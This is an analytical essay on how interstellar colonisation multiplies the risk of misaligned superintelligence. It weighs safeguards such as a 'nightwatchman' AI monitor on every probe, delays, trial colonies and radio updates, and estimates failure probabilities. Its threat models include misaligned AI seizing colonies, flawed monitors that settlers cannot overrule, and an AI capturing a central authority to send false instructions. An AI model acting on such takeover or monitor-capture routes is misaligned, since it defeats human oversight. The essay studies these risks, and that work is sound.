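A single colony could contain far more suffering than all of human history if digital minds can suffer, which is disputed. If each digital mind needed the same 20 watts as a human brain, the output of one star like the Sun could power about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> of them, more than a million billion times the number of people alive today.

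Rendall remarks that an attacker might want to rule other worlds rather than destroy them, which could mean astronomical suffering even if nobody went extinct. He adds that if most settlements became dystopias, the overall outcome could be bad even if some turned out very well. Someone who cares only about whether civilisation survives can accept many contained failures as long as enough colonies remain, but someone who also cares about suffering can't, because each additional failure may add as much suffering as the first. Giving colonies different AI designs doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't lower the average number of failures.

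## Preventing colonies from building unsafe AI

If outsiders can't rescue a colony once a misaligned superintelligence controls it, a safeguard has to work before the AI gains control. It might reduce the number of alignment attempts, lower the failure rate, replace many independent risks with a few shared ones, or limit the damage one failure does elsewhere. Most proposals help with one of these but make another worse.

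### Restraint from a distance

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that people should not settle space for at least several centuries. He is mainly concerned with politics and war within the Solar System. In *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, Milligan (2024) identifies four big worries in the book, none of them about AI: that weapons in space will make nuclear war on Earth more likely, that expansion will lead to an authoritarian world state, that people will use asteroids as weapons, and that a Mars colony will turn on Earth.

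*Not so dark skies*, Al Globus's article in The Space Review, examines six threats raised by Deudney. In one, "restraint reversal", military tension between Earth and nearby settlements could weaken treaties and make it harder to restrain dangerous technologies, including artificial superintelligence. In another, "monster multiplication", settlement creates many more teams developing new technology, and some of those teams may produce dangers that nobody foresaw. This second argument is close to the claim that every colony repeats the alignment problem, though Deudney doesn't estimate its probability.

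Globus accepts the point about more teams, but remarks that people could have said the same about the first flint arrowheads. He replies that nobody can know centuries in advance how treaties will fare. He also thinks even a superintelligence might have trouble crossing the vacuum between settlements. But the vacuum would also keep inspectors out.

Deudney writes that expansion is safe only if "configurations of restraining institutions" match its scope and powers. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford (2022) thinks people can build such institutions by making every colony part of a federation from its founding. He points out that a message takes at most 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, whereas a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787, when Americans drew up their federal constitution.

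Crawford's comparison works within the Solar System but not between stars. Forethought cites an estimate that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, and a message to Proxima Centauri takes about 17 times as long. His advice to set up the rules when a colony is founded still applies, but someone in the colony has to enforce them afterward.

### A nightwatchman for new AI

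Forethought wants a nightwatchman on every probe to do this enforcing. A supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, mentions such a nightwatchman in passing, as a way to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought notes that the basic idea is older than the supplement, and works it out in more detail, including how to supervise new AI. The nightwatchman would monitor industrial growth and audit how people used their computing power. It would allow a new superintelligence only if that AI was aligned with the nightwatchman or unable to interfere with it. Every probe leaving the star system would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman, so the protection would spread with the settlers.

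Checking that a new AI is aligned is much harder than checking that it can't interfere. The nightwatchman would have to judge alignment by working out the goals of a system that might be cleverer than itself, as a colony's old AI must when it helps to build a successor. It could rule out interference by isolating the new AI, limiting its hardware and keeping it weaker than the nightwatchman. A cautious nightwatchman might rely on this second test alone. But if settlers discovered a better design than the nightwatchman's own, it would have to ban the design or adopt it, and adopting it would mean attempting alignment again.

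The nightwatchman would mostly limit how far failures spread, and would not prevent all of them. Its code would protect property rights and forbid anyone from destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Otherwise, Forethought wants settlers to govern themselves however they wish. A misaligned AI that took over its own colony's government might not break any of these rules.

Even this narrow job would take extensive surveillance, and Forethought admits that surveillance technology built to stop terrorists can also find dissidents. Monitoring only large industrial facilities may be enough to catch people building interstellar probes. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a dangerous AI might start on much smaller hardware. The nightwatchman could monitor small computers too, which would be far more intrusive, or wait until an AI began to acquire factories, which would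 be riskier.

The code itself could also be wrong. It could end moral and social progress if it is too broad or too hard to change, but people will get round it if it is too narrow and rewrite it if it is too easy to change. With AI, the founders would first have to define superintelligence. Too broad a definition might prevent settlers from enhancing their own minds, and too narrow a definition might miss a design that nobody had thought of yet.

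### One attempt in place of millions

The nightwatchman is a superintelligence, so the founders would have to align it and it would have to stay aligned. Critics can argue that the plan replaces many alignment attempts with one that matters far more.

In the earlier example, 100 million colonies each make one attempt with a failure rate of one in 100 million, so the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. If every colony has a copy of the same nightwatchman, which prevents all these failures but has a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw that makes every copy misaligned, the chance of at least one misaligned superintelligence falls to 1 percent.

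As with a shared upgrade, individual nightwatchmen could also fail for local reasons, such as damage or an installation mistake. The table adds these failures to the 1 percent chance of a shared flaw.

| Local failures | Chance of at least one misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One nightwatchman in 1,000 stops working | 1.1% |
| One in 10 billion becomes misaligned | 2% |
| One in 100 million becomes misaligned | 64% |

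A nightwatchman that merely stops working does little harm here, because its colony is no worse off than a colony that never had one. So founders should design nightwatchmen to shut down when something goes wrong, though this would also give rebels a reason to break them. The 1.1 percent figure depends on the settlers being very good at alignment themselves. If their failure rate were 1 percent, the 100,000 unguarded colonies would produce about 1,000 misaligned superintelligences.

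Nightwatchmen look worse if we count the average number of colonies lost. An average of one colony fails without them, but using them carries a 1 percent chance of losing all 100 million, which is an average loss of one million. A flawed nightwatchman would already be in charge of every star system, so it would not have to cross space or break through anyone's defences.

With these figures, nightwatchmen therefore save colonies on average if each misaligned superintelligence has more than about a 1 percent chance of destroying every colony. If failures almost never spread beyond the colony where they start, the colonies do better without nightwatchmen. But if settlers working alone had a 10 percent failure rate, a nightwatchman with a 1 percent chance of a flaw would be the better choice even if no failure ever spread.

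In a footnote, Forethought sets the very high standard that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. Using the same design everywhere does not make this standard easier to meet. With 100 million colonies, keeping the expected number to 0.01 would require the chance of a shared flaw to be one in ten billion, which is also the chance of failure each colony would need if failures were independent.

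A defender of the plan can reply that one attempt can receive much more care than each of 100 million could. The founders, unlike settlers in a hurry, could spend centuries on it and consult all of civilisation's experts. The job is also narrower than running a colony, since it doesn't require working out how people should live. Forethought quotes a suggestion by Avi Parrack that the nightwatchman could combine highly intelligent but provably safe entities with narrow, programmed enforcement mechanisms. The programmed parts would have little opportunity to drift.

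This reply works well for rules such as "no probe leaves without a copy". It works less well for policing new AI, because recognising a misaligned superintelligence takes broad abilities. The nightwatchman must also be too strong for the settlers to overrule, so they could not correct its mistakes.

Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI with a precisely specified job, and suggests that backups, error correction and formally verified software might make the nightwatchman reliable enough. Those methods can protect a program and any property that can be written as a formula, but nobody has yet written a formula for what it means for one AI to be aligned with another. Providing the guarantees would therefore require solving much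 of the alignment problem, at least for one AI with a limited job.

### Making a flawed nightwatchman less dangerous

Giving different star systems different nightwatchmen would protect most colonies from any one flaw but make a flaw somewhere more likely. Putting three designs in every star system, none of them strong enough to defeat the other two, could soften this trade-off. If each design had an independent 1 percent chance of a flaw, the chance that at least two were flawed would be 0.03 percent. But separate designers often make the same mistakes. If a tenth of each design's risk came from a mistake common to all three, the chance of a flawed majority would be at least 0.1 percent.

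A less powerful monitor would do less damage if it went wrong. Stone quotes Jacob Watts's idea for a distributed system that instantly deletes everything irrelevant to its task and has little power, but alerts others to danger. Neighbouring colonies would hear the alarm years too late, so the colony's own government would have to act on it. That might work against a reckless laboratory, but it wouldn't work if the government was building the AI.

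The arrangement could also be temporary. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after people have settled every reachable star system, ideally once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies out of contact. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer reach the others. Colonies in the same galaxy could still endanger one another, because its stars stay together, and there could still be suffering inside a colony.

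### Settlements without the means

Another approach, which Ord suggests in his forum comment on 100 billion star systems, is to make sure that almost no settlement could cause a galaxy-wide disaster. Some settlements might have no people and only collect energy for a later project. Others might be low-tech utopias, or virtual worlds that machines maintain and whose inhabitants can't affect anything outside.

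Preventing most colonies from building a superintelligence would reduce the number of attempts. If only 1,000 of 100 million colonies could build one, and each tried once, a failure rate of one in 100,000 per attempt would keep the total risk at about 1 percent. If all 100 million could, the failure rate would have to be one in ten billion for the same total risk.

Keeping the other settlements limited is difficult. People in a low-tech utopia could rediscover computers within a few thousand years. Virtual worlds already run on computers, so their inhabitants might build an AI that escapes. The machines that collect energy or maintain the worlds also need control systems, and the founders would have to align any that are superintelligent. Something would have to stay behind to enforce the limits, although a guard against people without industry could be much weaker than a nightwatchman.

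Stone has considered limiting how many resources any civilisation may own, so that none has enough to trigger a disaster. This might prevent a civilisation from building a weapon that needs the energy of many stars. It would do little to prevent misaligned AI, since one star provides more than enough energy to build a superintelligence.

### Waiting before departure

Delay would lower the failure rate by giving people time to learn about alignment while they can still share what they learn. Suppose that research at home halves the failure rate every 50 years. Reducing it from 5 percent to below one in ten billion would then take 29 halvings, or 1,450 years. The 50-year pace is invented, but the wait would be less than 0.2 percent of the million years that each colony might last.

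The time would be most useful if people spent some of it on trial colonies. One reader of the nightwatchman essay proposed giving people ten times more resources at each step and evaluating the results before taking the next. The Solar System has room for several such steps, and news of a failure would arrive within hours. The trials would not be safe, since a misaligned superintelligence near Pluto would still be close to Earth, but they might reveal problems that planners had missed.

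Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying decisions about space governance as one way to keep humanity's options open. It also recommends making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary. Sending nightwatchmen to distant stars is hard to reconcile with this advice, because nobody could be sure of recalling them.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, Milan Ćirković warns that taking sceptics of colonisation too seriously creates a real risk of delaying or preventing human flourishing in space. Little would be lost on the timescale of space colonisation by spending a few centuries on alignment, but a delay with no agreed end might become permanent. It would help to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough to let colony ships leave.

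Everyone capable of launching would also have to wait. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review of *Dark Skies*, doubts that states could enforce a ban on settling Mars. The infrastructure would be large enough to monitor easily, but the advantages of going first might tempt a great power. It is unclear what the others would do to stop it. A ban on interstellar launches would have the same weakness, and a single violation could start the spread.

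### Safety updates by radio

Founders who left with an imperfect method could send updates later. These would lower the failure rate for attempts made after they arrived, but a colony 1,000 light-years away would get each update 1,000 years after it was sent. Updates also make failures less independent, because one bad update could reach every colony.

Testing each patch on a few colonies first would help. Home could send it to ten colonies within ten light-years, let them run it for a century and wait for their reports. This would add about 120 years to the delay, which is small compared with the journey across the galaxy. However, the test would miss a flaw that took 300 years to appear.

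Someone must also decide which updates to the nightwatchmen are legitimate. Forethought imagines everyone voting on a new rule for them. Sending the question from the centre of the galaxy to the most distant colonies, collecting their votes and sending back the result would take about 150,000 years. A small central authority could decide much faster, but an AI that captured it could send false instructions to every nightwatchman.

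Forethought expects that colonies will rarely need updates about new ways to destroy the universe, because people will probably have learned most of the relevant physics before they leave. But some alignment flaws may appear only after an AI has run for centuries in conditions nobody tried at home. The most distant colonies will eventually stop receiving updates, because the expansion of the universe will carry them beyond the reach of messages from the centre.

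### Relying on colonies to agree

Colonies might not need policing. Stone thinks one of the best reasons to worry less is that advanced civilisations may converge on the same values. If there are moral truths that any sufficiently wise civilisation discovers, such civilisations might all refuse to take reckless risks. Similar incentives or similarly designed AI systems could also lead colonies to refuse these risks. The colonies would only have to agree on avoiding disasters.

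Moral convergence among colonies would prevent deliberate harm and might stop rivals from racing. Careful colonies would presumably also make fewer attempts to build superintelligence and test each system for longer. But alignment failures are accidents, so even if a hundred million colonies all wanted to avoid a misaligned superintelligence, they could still build one by mistake. Their agreement would then help only if the AI came to share their moral views. If superintelligences also discovered moral truths and acted on them, misalignment would be much less dangerous, but then colonies would have less need to agree.

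AI could also keep colonies' values from converging. In an online debate about how to divide up space, one participant expected some religious believers to ask their AI to keep them faithful, and others to imitate them to prove their own loyalty. Another doubted that many people would choose this, or that a dogmatic colony would hold the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years. The first view seems more plausible for colonies that have a capable AI and little contact with outsiders. A colony could lock in caution about AI just as firmly, but nobody could count on every colony to do so.

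### Solving the problem before anyone leaves

Many of these difficulties would disappear if people agreed on a good safeguard before the first departure. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, expects that they will "just sort out some strategy for enforcing laws", for example by sending AI monitors along with the settlers. Finnveden is also fairly optimistic, provided that people solve alignment first. He thinks they will look for a solution if colonisation would predictably ruin the future, and that they will probably have very capable AI and plenty of time to find one, because interstellar travel is so difficult and slow.

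This is a strong argument against near-certain disaster because it requires only the people who send out the first colonies to be wise, not every colony. Stone agrees with most of it but worries about a hasty launch, perhaps in a period when AI has sped up technology more than it has improved people's judgement. Forethought also thinks it would be unwise to send probes first and nightwatchmen later, unless the probes are very slow or can't replicate.

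A nightwatchman launched after the settlers might still reach some colonies before they build unsafe AI. Suppose that settlers leave at 10 percent of the speed of light, and a nightwatchman follows 200 years later at 50 percent. It overtakes them 25 light-years from home, so it would arrive before them at any star farther away than that. But settlers bound for a star ten light-years away would have been there for 120 years when it arrived, which is long enough to build a superintelligence that could keep it out. If they had also launched their own probes outward at 50 percent of light speed, the nightwatchman could not catch those until they stopped.
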